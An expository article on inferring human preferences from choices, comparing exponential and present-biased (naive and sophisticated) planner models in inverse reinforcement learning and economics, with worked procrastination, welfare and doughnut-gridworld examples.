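# Present-biased and exponential planners in preference inference from human choices

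## Present-biased and exponential planners, and how they are fitted to choices

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they choose. Machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when the choices form a sequence. Economists do much the same work under the name of structural estimation, fitting the preference parameters of a decision model to data on behaviour. Both fields describe the person's situation with a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a reward (or utility), a number assigned to each outcome. The analyst observes the states and actions and tries to infer the reward.

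Different preferences can lead to the same choices. Someone who joins a gym and never goes may dislike exercise but enjoy being a member, or may want to be fit but keep putting off the first visit. To infer the reward from behaviour, the analyst has to assume a planner model, a rule by which the person turns a reward into choices. The usual assumption is a time-consistent planner, who discounts the future exponentially and never drops a plan merely because time has passed. The main alternative is a present-biased planner, who gives extra weight to immediate costs and rewards and so may put off what they had planned.

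### From a reward to choices and back

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat a planner model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from the policy. They distinguish two reasons for doing this. Any reward that reproduces the person's behaviour is enough to make a machine imitate them, but an analyst who wants to know the person's preferences needs the correct reward.

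People do not always choose the same thing in the same situation, so the planner model has to give probabilities. Most work uses softmax choice:

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the value of everything that follows, and α is the precision. If two actions differ in value by 1, a person with α = 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with α = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time.

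Economists reached the same formula by another road, the dynamic logit model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the two derivations side by side. The economist supposes that each action carries, on top of its reward r(s, a), a small shock that the person knows about and the analyst does not (a headache, say, or a lift from a friend). The person simply takes the action with the highest total, with no randomness at all. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, with mean zero and scale 1/α, then the probability that an action comes out on top is exactly the softmax formula. The person also knows that there will be new shocks tomorrow, and this enters the value of the future:

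Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = (1/α) log Σ_a exp(α Q(s, a))

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ and δ is the discount factor per period.

The IRL derivation, known as maximum causal entropy, gives the same softmax and the same recursion for Q and V without using shocks. It selects the most random policy that reproduces certain averages in the observed behaviour (such as time on motorways or number of hills), so that it assumes no more structure than the data require. The multipliers that enforce these averages are the reward weights. The two methods therefore give identical choice probabilities, although economists interpret the randomness as the analyst's ignorance, whereas in IRL the policy itself is random.

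The equivalence does not cover all forms of IRL. Rawat and Rust point out that Bayesian IRL, an older variant, applies softmax to values from a planner who expects to choose perfectly from tomorrow on. A future state with two actions worth 10 each has a value of 10 in Bayesian IRL but 10 + log 2 ≈ 10.69 in dynamic logit with α = 1, because a second chance at a favourable shock raises the expected value of the best choice. The noisy present-biased planners of Skalse and Abate follow the Bayesian convention. A difference in fit between one of these planners and an economist's exponential model could therefore come entirely from how they handle noise, not from discounting.

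### Three discount functions

A discount function gives the weight today of a reward t periods away.

- Exponential: δ^t
- Hyperbolic: 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting
- Quasi-hyperbolic: 1 for t = 0, and βδ^t for every later t

The parameter β measures present bias. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014), in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, note that β = 1 gives the exponential model and that the departure from it is minimal, because the step from today to tomorrow is discounted by a factor of βδ and each later step by δ. They describe β as stretching the subjective distance between now and the next period. With β = 0.8 and a daily δ of 0.999, the first day of delay discounts a reward as much as about 224 later days combined.

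Suppose someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. For an exponential discounter, the first choice requires 110δ < 100, so δ must be below about 0.909. The second requires 110δ^31 > 100δ^30, so δ must be above about 0.909, and no δ satisfies both conditions. The other two functions can fit both choices, as the present values below show.

| Discounting | $100 now | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
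|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 100.00 | 104.50 | 21.46 | 22.43 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.90 | 100.00 | 99.00 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 100.00 | 91.67 | 14.29 | 15.28 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.999 | 100.00 | 87.91 | 77.63 | 85.31 |

(The table treats a dollar as a unit of reward enjoyed on the day it arrives, which is a questionable assumption about money.)

Both of those choices happen today, so they show only that the person's trade-offs depend on how far off the rewards are. If the person still discounts by distance from the present a month later, they reverse their earlier choice. On day 30, the choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days has become a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the person takes the $100. Exponential discounting is the only form that rules out such reversals for every possible stream of rewards, a result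 that Skalse and Abate trace to Robert Strotz's 1955 work.

### Planning with a future self who may not cooperate

When preferences can change over time, "the best plan" is ambiguous, so the analyst must specify what the person believes about their own later choices. Skalse and Abate show this with a gym example. A person can buy a membership (reward −1) or go home (0). A member can then exercise (−16) or go home (0), and exercising brings a reward of 30 one period later. Discounting is hyperbolic with k = 1, so a reward t periods away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t).

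At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, buying and then going home is worth −1, and going home at once is worth 0, so the best plan is to buy and exercise. Once the person is inside the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so they now prefer to leave.

A resolute agent keeps its initial preferences, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent also buys it, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home without exercising, so it never buys the membership. All three have the same reward and discount function. Under exponential discounting they would behave alike, and with these rewards none would buy a membership and go straight home. An analyst who assumes an exponential planner therefore has to attribute the naive agent's behavior to noise or infer a different reward.

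With quasi-hyperbolic discounting the difference between naive and sophisticated planning comes down to one term. The naive agent values an action as

Q_N(s, a) = r(s, a) + βδ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) **V_E(s′)**

V_E(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + δ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V_E(s′) ]

and the sophisticated agent as

Q_S(s, a) = r(s, a) + βδ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) **V_S(s′)**

V_S(s) = r(s, a\*) + δ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a\*) V_S(s′), where a\* is the action that maximises Q_S(s, ·)

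V_E is what the future would be worth if an exponential planner took over tomorrow, and V_S is what it will be worth given what the person will really do. The sum for V_S contains no β because, from today's viewpoint, tomorrow and the day after differ only by a factor of δ. β affects V_S through a\*, the prediction of tomorrow's choice. A partially naive agent predicts that choice using a β between the true one and 1.

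The gym example also works under these recursions, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Inside the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so the person will go home. The naive agent nevertheless gives membership a continuation value of −16 + 30 = 14, and buys it because −1 + 0.5 × 14 = 6. The sophisticated agent gives membership a continuation value of 0, so buying is worth −1 and the agent does not buy.

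Naive planning is also easier to fit than sophisticated planning. The analyst solves the exponential problem once and then multiplies the continuation value by βδ. DellaVigna (2018) stresses this convenience in *Structural Behavioral Economics* and adds that the naive version seems to be an acceptable approximation in several settings. Sophisticated planning can have more than one solution for the same reward, so Skalse and Abate need a tie-breaking convention to define unique sophisticated values.

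How much present bias matters in practice depends on things the analyst may not observe. DellaVigna, building on work by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, calibrates a model of an employee who must complete tedious paperwork to join a retirement plan. The employee would save $6 a day, the employer adds 50%, and the daily δ is 0.9998. An exponential planner aged 30 signs up at once unless the paperwork costs the equivalent of more than $13,835. With β = 0.8, a sophisticated planner would delay by 30 days only if the cost were at least around $350. A naive planner puts off the paperwork whenever the cost is above about $6, expects to do it tomorrow, and makes the same calculation the next day.

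This calculation assumes that the paperwork costs the same every day. Under that assumption, the large number of people who fail to sign up seems to be decisive evidence for naivety. If the cost instead varies uniformly between $40 and $60, the naive employee still never signs up, while the exponential one does so with probability 0.547 each day. If it varies between $0 and $100, the daily probability is about 0.18 for the naive employee and 0.245 for the exponential one, so both sign up soon and data on delay would barely distinguish them. It can therefore be hard to infer a planner from delay alone, but some data sets include more than delay, and the later cases differ a good deal in this respect.

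### Testing a fitted planner

An analyst fits a planner model by searching for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to those choices. If a model gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to two observed choices, its log-likelihood is log 0.8 + log 0.6 ≈ −0.73. Guessing by coin toss would score −1.39, and closer to zero is better. Held-out log-likelihood is the same sum, calculated over choices not used in fitting.

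The exponential model is the quasi-hyperbolic model with β fixed at 1, so freeing β can never lower the best in-sample likelihood and will almost always raise it a little, even if nobody in the data is present-biased. Some of the gain comes from fitting chance patterns in the sample. Suppose an exponential model correctly gives a 50% chance of taking the sooner reward, and in ten observed choices the person happens to take it six times. A model with a free β can move its prediction to 60% and raise the log-likelihood from −6.93 to −6.73. On ten new choices that split evenly, its log-likelihood is −7.14, compared with −6.93 for the exponential model. An extra parameter improves the held-out log-likelihood only if it captures a pattern that recurs in new choices.

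The guarantee that the more general model fits at least as well in-sample applies only to nested models. Hyperbolic discounting does not contain exponential discounting, except in the trivial case of no discounting. Some analysts also fix δ at a plausible value, estimate only β, and compare the result with a model that estimates only δ. Each model then has one free discounting parameter, and either could fit better, even in-sample.

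A model is easier to test successfully when the held-out choices are of the same sort as those used to fit it. Rawat and Rust cite an IRL model of taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-out sample. That is a real achievement, but the held-out trips were on the same streets, and a model can predict such trips well by capturing drivers' habits without correctly identifying the reasons for them.

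A harder test of a fitted model is whether it predicts choices after incentives change. Daniel McFadden and colleagues fitted a model of how people travelled around the San Francisco Bay Area before the BART rail system opened, used it to predict BART's ridership, and then compared the prediction with actual ridership. DellaVigna judges that the forecasts were generally quite accurate. He also describes two models of job search among unemployed Hungarians that fitted the main sample about equally well. The models differed over whether people get used to a lower income, not over discounting. To fit the data, one of them had to include a group of workers whose search effort responded to benefits with an elasticity of around 50. When applied to an earlier and smaller benefit reform, that model predicted enormous responses that did not occur, while the other predicted the responses fairly well.

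Different rewards can produce the same behaviour in one environment, so models that agree on old choices can disagree on new ones. In the gym example, this time with an exponential planner and δ = 1, adding 5 to the reward for buying (making it 4) and subtracting 5 from the reward for each action inside the gym leaves behaviour unchanged. Buying and exercising is still worth 13 and the choice inside is unaffected, so no amount of data from this gym could separate the two rewards. If the gym then starts turning away 19 in 20 buyers after they have paid, the two rewards predict different choices. Under the original reward, buying is worth −1 + 14/20 = −0.3, so the person goes home. Under the altered reward, it is worth 4 + 9/20 = 4.45, so the person buys. The altered reward wrongly describes someone who likes buying memberships, but this error does not worsen the fit until the rules change.

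A correct forecast under new incentives does not prove that the inferred reward is right. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about changed environments are the same for every reward that explains the original data. A policy change of that kind can provide evidence against a planner model, but it cannot show which of those rewards is right.

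## One task and one deadline: what an exponential model infers from a procrastinator

A person can do a task that has a disutility of c that day and brings a reward of v = 10 one day later, such as spending an hour on a claim form to get money. The person is present-biased, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and makes softmax choices with α = 1. Not doing the task has a utility of 0. With these values, an exponential model can fit the person's choices perfectly and still infer the wrong reward.

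### A perfect fit with the wrong reward

Suppose the task has a cost of 8 and the person has one chance to do it, today. The cost is immediate and counts in full, while β shrinks the delayed reward, so doing the task is worth −8 + 0.7 × 10 = −1. With α = 1, the log-odds of doing it are also −1, so the probability is 0.27.

Now suppose the person has to make a binding decision one day ahead. Cost and reward are both in the future, so β multiplies both, and doing the task is worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4. The probability of choosing to do it rises to 0.80. Naive and sophisticated people behave alike in both decisions, because neither decision leaves anything for a later self to decide.

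An analyst observes many of the on-the-day choices, knows that the cost is 8, and assumes an exponential planner with δ = 1. Under that assumption the log-odds are v − 8, so the observed value of −1 implies v = 7, which is the true reward multiplied by β. The analyst concludes that the task is not worth doing, although the same person, asked a day earlier, would usually have chosen to do it.

The table compares this model with the true one. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per choice, in nats (natural-log units). Lower is better, and giving each option a 50% probability yields a loss of 0.69.

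| When the person decides | True probability of doing the task | Exponential prediction, v = 7 | Loss, true model | Loss, exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the day | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| One day ahead | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.12 |

The exponential model predicts the advance choices much worse than a coin toss would. But if the analyst had tested it on held-out choices made on the day, it would have scored 0.58 again and shown no sign of a problem.

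Collecting more on-the-day choices would not help. Their log-odds are βv − c, so even with c known they identify only the product βv. A person with β = 0.5 and v = 14 behaves on the day exactly like one with β = 1 and v = 7, whatever the cost. Advance choices separate them. With c = 8, the log-odds one day ahead are 3 for the first person and −1 for the second. An analyst who knows c and δ can find β by combining the two kinds of choice, because a person's advance log-odds exceed their on-the-day log-odds by (1 − β)c. Here that difference is 2.4, so β is 0.7.

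No exponential model with δ between 0 and 1 can fit both kinds of choice, whatever values v, c and α take. It values the task at −c + δv on the day and at δ(−c + δv) one day ahead, so the two values have the same sign, but this person's log-odds are −1 on the day and 1.4 one day ahead. If an analyst fits equal numbers of both kinds of choice, with δ and v free, the fit keeps improving as δ approaches 0 and v approaches infinity with δv held at 7. With δ = 0.1 and v = 70, for example, the model still matches the on-the-day choices and gives a probability of 0.475 one day ahead. The inferred reward is then seven times too large, and the advance predictions are still slightly worse than a coin toss.

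When the pleasant part comes first, the error has the opposite effect on the analyst's conclusion. Suppose a cake gives 5 units of pleasure now and causes 6 units of discomfort tomorrow. The same person values eating it at 5 − 0.7 × 6 = 0.8 and eats it 69% of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 infers a discomfort of 4.2 and concludes that the cake is good for the person on balance. In both cases β reduces the weight the person gives to later outcomes, so the analyst undervalues work with delayed benefits and underestimates the harm done by treats.

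### Waiting for the deadline

The next example lowers the cost to 6 and gives the person ten days. Each day they decide only whether to do the task now, and their choices have no noise. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) uses this kind of problem to study procrastination.

To a naive agent, doing the task today is worth −6 + 7 = 1 and doing it tomorrow is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. They wait, expecting to do it tomorrow, and repeat the same calculation each day until the tenth, when they do it because the only alternative is to get nothing. For an exponential agent with the same reward, the task is worth 4 on any day. If δ is exactly 1, the agent is indifferent between days, and O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that people act when indifferent. If δ is slightly below 1, acting on the first day is strictly best.

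Delay is harmless in this version, so a sophisticated agent would wait as well. Delay is harmful in another example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. A person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that evening's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is 0.5. A time-consistent agent writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. A naive agent prefers losing 5 next week to losing 3 now, since 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. They reason the same way in the second and third weeks, so they write the report on the last Saturday and miss the best film. A sophisticated agent foresees this and writes the report on the second Saturday.

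An analyst who assumed the naive agent was an exponential planner with δ near 1 would infer from the agent's choice that they minded missing the last film least, when it was actually their favourite.

To avoid conclusions like this, the analyst can add a reason to wait to the exponential model, such as a higher task cost. If the cost of the ten-day task exceeds its reward, and there is a penalty for missing the deadline, an exponential agent with δ just below 1 will put the task off until the last day. This fits the delay perfectly, but it misrepresents a task with a net value of 4 as one the person does only to avoid the penalty.

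Without a deadline, an exponential model may need an enormous cost to explain the delay, as with the $13,835 of paperwork in the retirement example. DellaVigna describes a similar estimate by Handel for health insurance. Some employees at a large firm had a plan that became at least $1,000 a year worse than another available plan, however much care they used, and 80% of them kept it. Handel fitted a standard model to a wider group of the firm's employees and estimated a switching cost of $1,729, with a standard error of only $28. Handel considered this far too much to be the value of the time it takes to switch, and DellaVigna suspects procrastination or something like it. The small standard error shows that the estimate is precise given the model, but not that employees really face such a cost.

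Costs that vary from day to day are a more plausible addition. Suppose the cost of the task is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 10, with an average of 6 as before. An exponential agent with δ = 1 now has a good reason to wait, since the cost may be lower tomorrow. On the last day, the agent acts whatever the cost, and acting is worth 4 on average. On the day before, the agent acts only if the cost is below 6, which has a probability of 0.5. The probability of acting is 0.375 one day earlier and 0.30 the day before that. About 22% of agents who start with four days left act only on the last day, even though none of them is present-biased.

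A rush before a deadline is weak evidence of procrastination. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, give the example of a parking fine due within 30 days. In it, a time-consistent payer and a sophisticated present-biased payer with β = 0.8 have slightly different cost distributions, and their daily probabilities of paying never differ by more than half a percentage point. The paper also proves a much more general result of the same kind.

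The analyst could also attribute the delay to noise, but how well this works depends on how the noise is modelled. If the cost is again fixed at 6 and each agent chooses by softmax with α = 1 but expects to choose perfectly from tomorrow on, acting and waiting are both worth 4 to the exponential agent. It therefore acts with a probability of 0.5 each day, and the probability that it still hasn't acted after nine days is 1 in 512. The naive agent acts with a probability of only 0.14 each day and reaches the last day 25% of the time. Under the economists' convention, the noise consists of daily shocks that the person expects to continue, so the exponential agent waits for a favourable shock. It is then about equally likely to finish on any of the ten days, which gives the last day a probability of about 10%. One last-day finish would be unremarkable under this model, but five in a row would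 have a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

The remaining explanation is extreme impatience, which does not always work. In the ten-day task, δ = 0.7 makes acting worth 1 today and 0.7 tomorrow, so an impatient exponential agent acts at once. Impatience can explain the film example if the reward for the report arrives on a fixed date, but δ must be below about 0.61 per week, which makes anything a year away practically worthless. DellaVigna cites an even more extreme estimate from tax filers, a δ of 0.53 per day.

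The analyst can also keep β out of the discounting by putting it into the reward. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki point out that present-biased choices can come from a person with one utility function for today and a different one for every later day. They need an extra axiom to make the second function β times the first. In the example with c = 8, the analyst could give the task a utility of −8 if it is done today and −5.6 if it is done later, and give the reward a utility of 7. The total is then 7 − 8 = −1 on the day and 7 − 5.6 = 1.4 one day ahead. This fits all the choices and treats them all as genuine preferences, with no bias.

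### Is the person making a mistake?

If every choice reflects a genuine preference, the analyst may have nothing to correct. With c = 8, the person would commit to the task a day ahead but would rather skip it on the day. An analyst who calls the second choice a mistake needs a reason to trust the first one more.

O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the advance choice. They judge outcomes by long-run utility, v − c, as seen from an imaginary period 0 in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. The task is worth 2 by this measure. They use it because present bias is meant to describe self-control problems, in which people pursue immediate gratification day by day. They think the natural standard is how a fully informed person would now want to behave in the future.

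O'Donoghue and Rabin also admit that welfare comparisons are "in principle problematic" when a person's preferences disagree over time. One alternative is the Pareto criterion, which counts an outcome as better only if at least one temporal self prefers it and none prefers the other. By this criterion, the naive agent's choice in the film example is worse than writing the report in week 1. Writing it then costs the first self 3, against 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 for missing the last film, and all the later selves are better off with the report already done. But the criterion cannot rank week 1 against week 2, because the first self prefers week 2 (a cost of 2.5 rather than 3) and the second self prefers week 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin find it too strict, since a single self can block an outcome that nearly all the others want.

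Counting selves in this way assumes that the selves do not care about films they have already missed. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, objects that choices cannot test any such assumption, because nobody can choose their past. He also considers it arbitrary to defer to one of a person's objectives over another, and he shows that the β–δ model can easily support the opposite verdict.

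Suppose the person's true preferences are exponential with a discount factor of 0.7 per day, but they mistakenly give too much weight to the distant future. On the day, the task is truly worth −8 + 7 = −1, so skipping it is correct. One day ahead, it is truly worth 0.7 × (−8) + 0.49 × 10 = −0.7, but the person weights the reward by 0.7 instead of 0.49 and so values the task at 1.4. Planning to do the task is therefore the mistake. Bernheim calls this "future bias", and it predicts the same behaviour as present bias.

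In another of his versions, a patient planner bargains with a doer who cares only about today, and β is the planner's bargaining weight. On the day of the task, the planner values it at 2 and the doer at −8, so the weighted total is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−8) = −1. One day ahead, the doer gives the task no weight and the total is 1.4. The predictions are again identical, but it is unclear whose welfare should count. All these versions predict unseen choices as well as the present-biased model does, so a test of fit cannot distinguish between them. It can still count against the exponential analyst's inference of v = 7 with δ = 1, because that model, unlike these versions, fails to predict advance choices.

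*Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) makes the same objection with the example of Norma, who plans to have salad for lunch but then orders pizza. Perhaps she is weak-willed at lunchtime, or perhaps people are happiest living in the moment and she overthinks when she plans ahead. Defining a mistake as a choice against her true preferences doesn't help, because the analyst was hoping to learn those preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes.

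Their preferred approach comes from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009). The analyst first states which choices to defer to, then ranks one option above another only if, in those choices, the person never picks the second when the first is available. Setting β to 1 means ignoring every choice that has immediate consequences. If the analyst defers to those choices as well as the ones made in advance, the answer is a range. Without the noise, the person with v = 10 does the task on the day if it costs less than 7, and commits to it one day ahead if it costs less than 10. A task that costs 6 is therefore worth doing by both standards, one that costs 11 is worth doing by neither, and one that costs 8 is ambiguous. The net value of the task that costs 8 is between −1 and 2, measured in units of cost on the day.

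Bernheim and Taubinsky allow an analyst to exclude a choice as a mistake if the person chooses differently under some other framing or menu and the original choice rests on a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences. Weakness of will alone does not qualify. If Norma orders a pizza knowing exactly what it will do to her, a critic who objects is disagreeing with her about what matters.

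This test seems to treat naive and sophisticated people differently. In the film example, the naive agent waits in each of the first two weeks because they wrongly believe they will write the report the following Saturday. Those two delays rest on false forecasts, so an analyst could call them mistakes without claiming that the long-run self has any special authority. The third week's delay is not a mistake in this sense, because by then the agent correctly expects to write the report on the last Saturday. A sophisticated person who skips the task with c = 8 has made no false forecast either.

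O'Donoghue and Rabin also construct a case in which the naive agent does badly. A person with β = 0.5 must do a task on one of three days. Doing it on day 1 brings a delayed reward of 1 at no cost, on day 2 a delayed reward of 8 at an immediate cost of 5, and on day 3 no reward at a cost of 1. On day 1 the person waits, because day 2 looks worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 against 0.5 for acting now. On day 2, acting is worth −5 + 4 = −1 and waiting is worth −0.5, so they wait again. They end up with a cost of 1 and no reward, when they could have had a reward of 1 at no cost. No time-consistent agent would do this, whatever their discount factor, and the outcome is bad whichever self's preferences count.

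Asking people whether they would like to be held to their plans may not settle the harder cases. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that a bias in either of two choices can also affect a choice between them. Someone who answers ahead of time also answers from the planner's point of view, which is the one in dispute.

Bernheim's work with Rangel does offer some support for the long-run criterion. When a β–δ consumer spreads a budget over a lifetime, a spending path passes a weak form of the Pareto test exactly when it is the best path as judged at the first moment. If that moment is short, nearly all spending lies in its future and β multiplies nearly everything equally, so the paths that pass are close to those the long-run criterion recommends. The result does not carry over to the one-off task with c = 8, because the self who must do the work prefers to skip it, so the Pareto test cannot rank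 doing it above skipping it.

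## The doughnut shop gridworld: inferring preferences from tempted agents

In the task with c = 8, the analyst could find β only by combining choices made on the day with choices made in advance. A path across a map can provide some evidence of both kinds, since the first steps suggest where a person meant to go and the last steps show where they ended up. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses such paths to infer what an agent values when it may be present-biased, mistaken about the facts, or both. One of the paper's motivating cases is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what this person values.

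### Two walks to lunch

A gridworld is a simplified map on which an agent moves one square at a time. Here the agent can eat at either of two branches of a doughnut store (D1 and D2), a vegetarian café or a noodle shop. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point than D2, but the shortest route to the café goes past D2.

Alice starts along the shortest route to the café but stops at D2 to eat doughnuts. This is a poor path whichever food she prefers, since she should have gone to D1 for doughnuts or kept walking to the café. Evans and colleagues explain this by modelling her as a naive agent who headed for the café without foreseeing that she would give in near D2. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She expects to give in if she walks past D2, so she takes a longer route to the café.

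Both agents discount hyperbolically. Each restaurant has an immediate utility, which the agent receives on arrival, and a delayed utility, which follows one step later. A doughnut can therefore be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards.

The following numbers are only an illustration. A doughnut has an immediate utility of 12 and a delayed utility of −9, so its total is 3. The café has an immediate utility of 0 and a delayed utility of 14. With k = 1, the options have these values at the start and at the junction beside D2:

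| Option | Steps from start | Value at start | Steps from junction | Value at junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 3 | 1.20 | – | – |
| D2 | 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Café, short route | 6 | 1.75 | 3 | 2.80 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 1.40 | – | – |

Alice starts for the café because its value, 1.75, is the highest in the first column of values. At the junction the doughnut is worth 3.00 and the café 2.80, so she turns off. Beth knows that she would end up at D2 if she took the short route. D2 is worth only 0.90 to her at the start, so she chooses the long route, worth 1.40. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to D1.

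With the other numbers fixed, Alice's path implies that the café's utility is above 9.6, or she would have gone to D1 at the start, and below 15, or she would have walked past D2. Beth's detour implies a utility between 12 and 15, because below 12 the long walk would not be worth it, and above 15 she could take the short route without stopping for a doughnut.

Splitting each restaurant's utility in two loosens these limits. If each restaurant had a single utility, received on arrival, Alice's path would require the café to be worth between 1.75 and 2 times as much as a doughnut. In the example with delayed utilities, the café's total utility can be between 3.2 and 5 times the doughnut's.

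An exponential planner would take either path only by noise. From n steps away, a doughnut is worth δ^n × (12 − 9δ), which is always positive, so with δ below 1 the planner prefers D1 to the identical but more distant D2. For the same reason, it prefers to reach the café by the short route. If δ is exactly 1, distance matters only if each step has a cost, and even a tiny cost restores both preferences.

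### Inferring the utilities, the beliefs and the bias together

An analyst who sees only the path doesn't know whether the agent is tempted, ignorant or careless. Evans and colleagues therefore describe an agent by its utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), its discount rate k and its choice-noise parameter α. They put independent uniform priors on all of these, over bounded intervals for the continuous quantities.

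The method is then ordinary Bayesian inference. The analyst replaces each continuous quantity with a finite list of values. For each combination of values, the planner model gives a probability for every observed step, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole path. The analyst multiplies this by the combination's prior probability, then divides by the sum of these products over all combinations to get the posterior. The probability that the agent prefers the café is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all combinations in which the café has the higher total utility. The only approximation comes from using finite lists. The analysis runs in WebPPL, a programming language in which the researcher writes the agent as a short program and the system infers the unknown values from the agent's choices.

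The planner also expects its own later choices to be noisy, which neither Bayesian IRL nor dynamic logit assumes in this form. Suppose a future state offers one action worth 1 and another worth 0, with α = 1 and no discounting. This planner values the state at 0.73, the average reward it expects, while the value is 1 under Bayesian IRL and 1.31 under dynamic logit. All the agent types in the study share this convention, so it does not by itself favour any of them.

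The time-consistent agent in the comparison does not discount at all (δ = 1), so the study never fits an exponential planner with δ free. This probably matters little for Alice's and Beth's paths, since no value of δ explains either of them.

If the analyst assumes that D1 and D2 are equally good and that the agent knows which restaurants are open, Alice's path can be explained by her being either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, the posterior favours utilities that make the café better than the doughnuts, but not by too much. For Beth, the café's utility and k must balance, because a stronger bias requires a better café to make the detour worthwhile.

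Ignorance could also explain Beth's long route. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She could have gone for noodles, found the shop shut, and eaten at the café instead. If she strongly believed the shop was open, her path is most probable when she likes noodles a lot. Otherwise, how much she likes noodles doesn't affect the path's probability, so the analyst learns nothing about that preference.

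These explanations imply different choices in other situations. If Alice could order lunch before leaving home, a naive Alice would choose the café, while an Alice who preferred D2, or didn't know about D1, would order doughnuts from D2. Telling Alice about D1 would change her plans only if she hadn't known about it. The study did not include such tests, but data from them could distinguish temptation from the other explanations.

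### Doughnuts twice, café once

Evans and colleagues' full model infers an agent's preferences from three episodes in which it chooses where to eat lunch. The agent eats at the doughnut store twice and at the café once, taking the same detour as Beth to get there. The model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. It can explain the agent's walking the long way round to the café only as noise, and because it infers a noisy agent, its predictions about later choices are vague. The full model can explain the detour as deliberate and the doughnuts as lapses.

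The paper compares a model with hyperbolic discounting to one with no discounting. An exponential planner with δ below 1 might have given results between the two. It still could not explain the detour without noise, but it could explain a doughnut lunch as impatience if the store was the nearer option that day. The paper may therefore overstate how wrong a more flexible exponential model would be about the doughnuts.

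A probability of 0.59 also supports only a weak conclusion. If the prior treated the two restaurants alike, the three episodes moved the odds from even to about 1.4 to 1. The paper attaches a 95% margin of ±0.05, which is odd because a calculation by exact enumeration has no sampling error. The probability depends on prior assumptions about how noisy people's choices are. It rises when Evans and colleagues make high noise less likely in advance, because noise is the main competing explanation of the detour.

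### What human judges made of the same paths

Evans and colleagues had no independent record of what the agent valued, so they compared the model's inferences with people's. The participants judged the preferences of an artificial agent on a map rather than choosing a lunch or a route themselves.

The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups, one for Alice's path and one for Beth's. They knew the agent had accurate knowledge, and they had already seen two episodes suggesting that it preferred the café. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

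This shows that people find the present-biased explanations natural once they have reason to think the agent prefers the café. It doesn't test whether they would infer that preference from the path. The researchers also supplied the explanations, although they took them from the most common answers in a pilot study where people wrote their own.

The second experiment removed most of this help. There were no earlier episodes, the agent might have false beliefs, and participants explained the path in their own words. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path in a version where D1 and D2 could differ in quality. Another 40 explained Beth's path in a version where the noodle shop was closed. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and scored the corresponding properties in the model by how probable each one made the observed path.

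People and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring categories for both paths. Temptation scored lower than explanations based on false belief or simple preference, such as that the agent did not know D1 was open or liked D2 better. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of utilities that the temptation explanation requires. In the illustration above, if the prior for the café's utility were uniform between 0 and 30, only 18% of that range would produce Alice's path at k = 1. Bayesian inference penalises an explanation that works only for such specific values.

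The third experiment comes closest to testing inferred values. Fifty people saw the three lunches and said whether the agent preferred the café or the doughnut store, and 54% said the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59% and report that most participants, like the model, inferred that the agent preferred the café.

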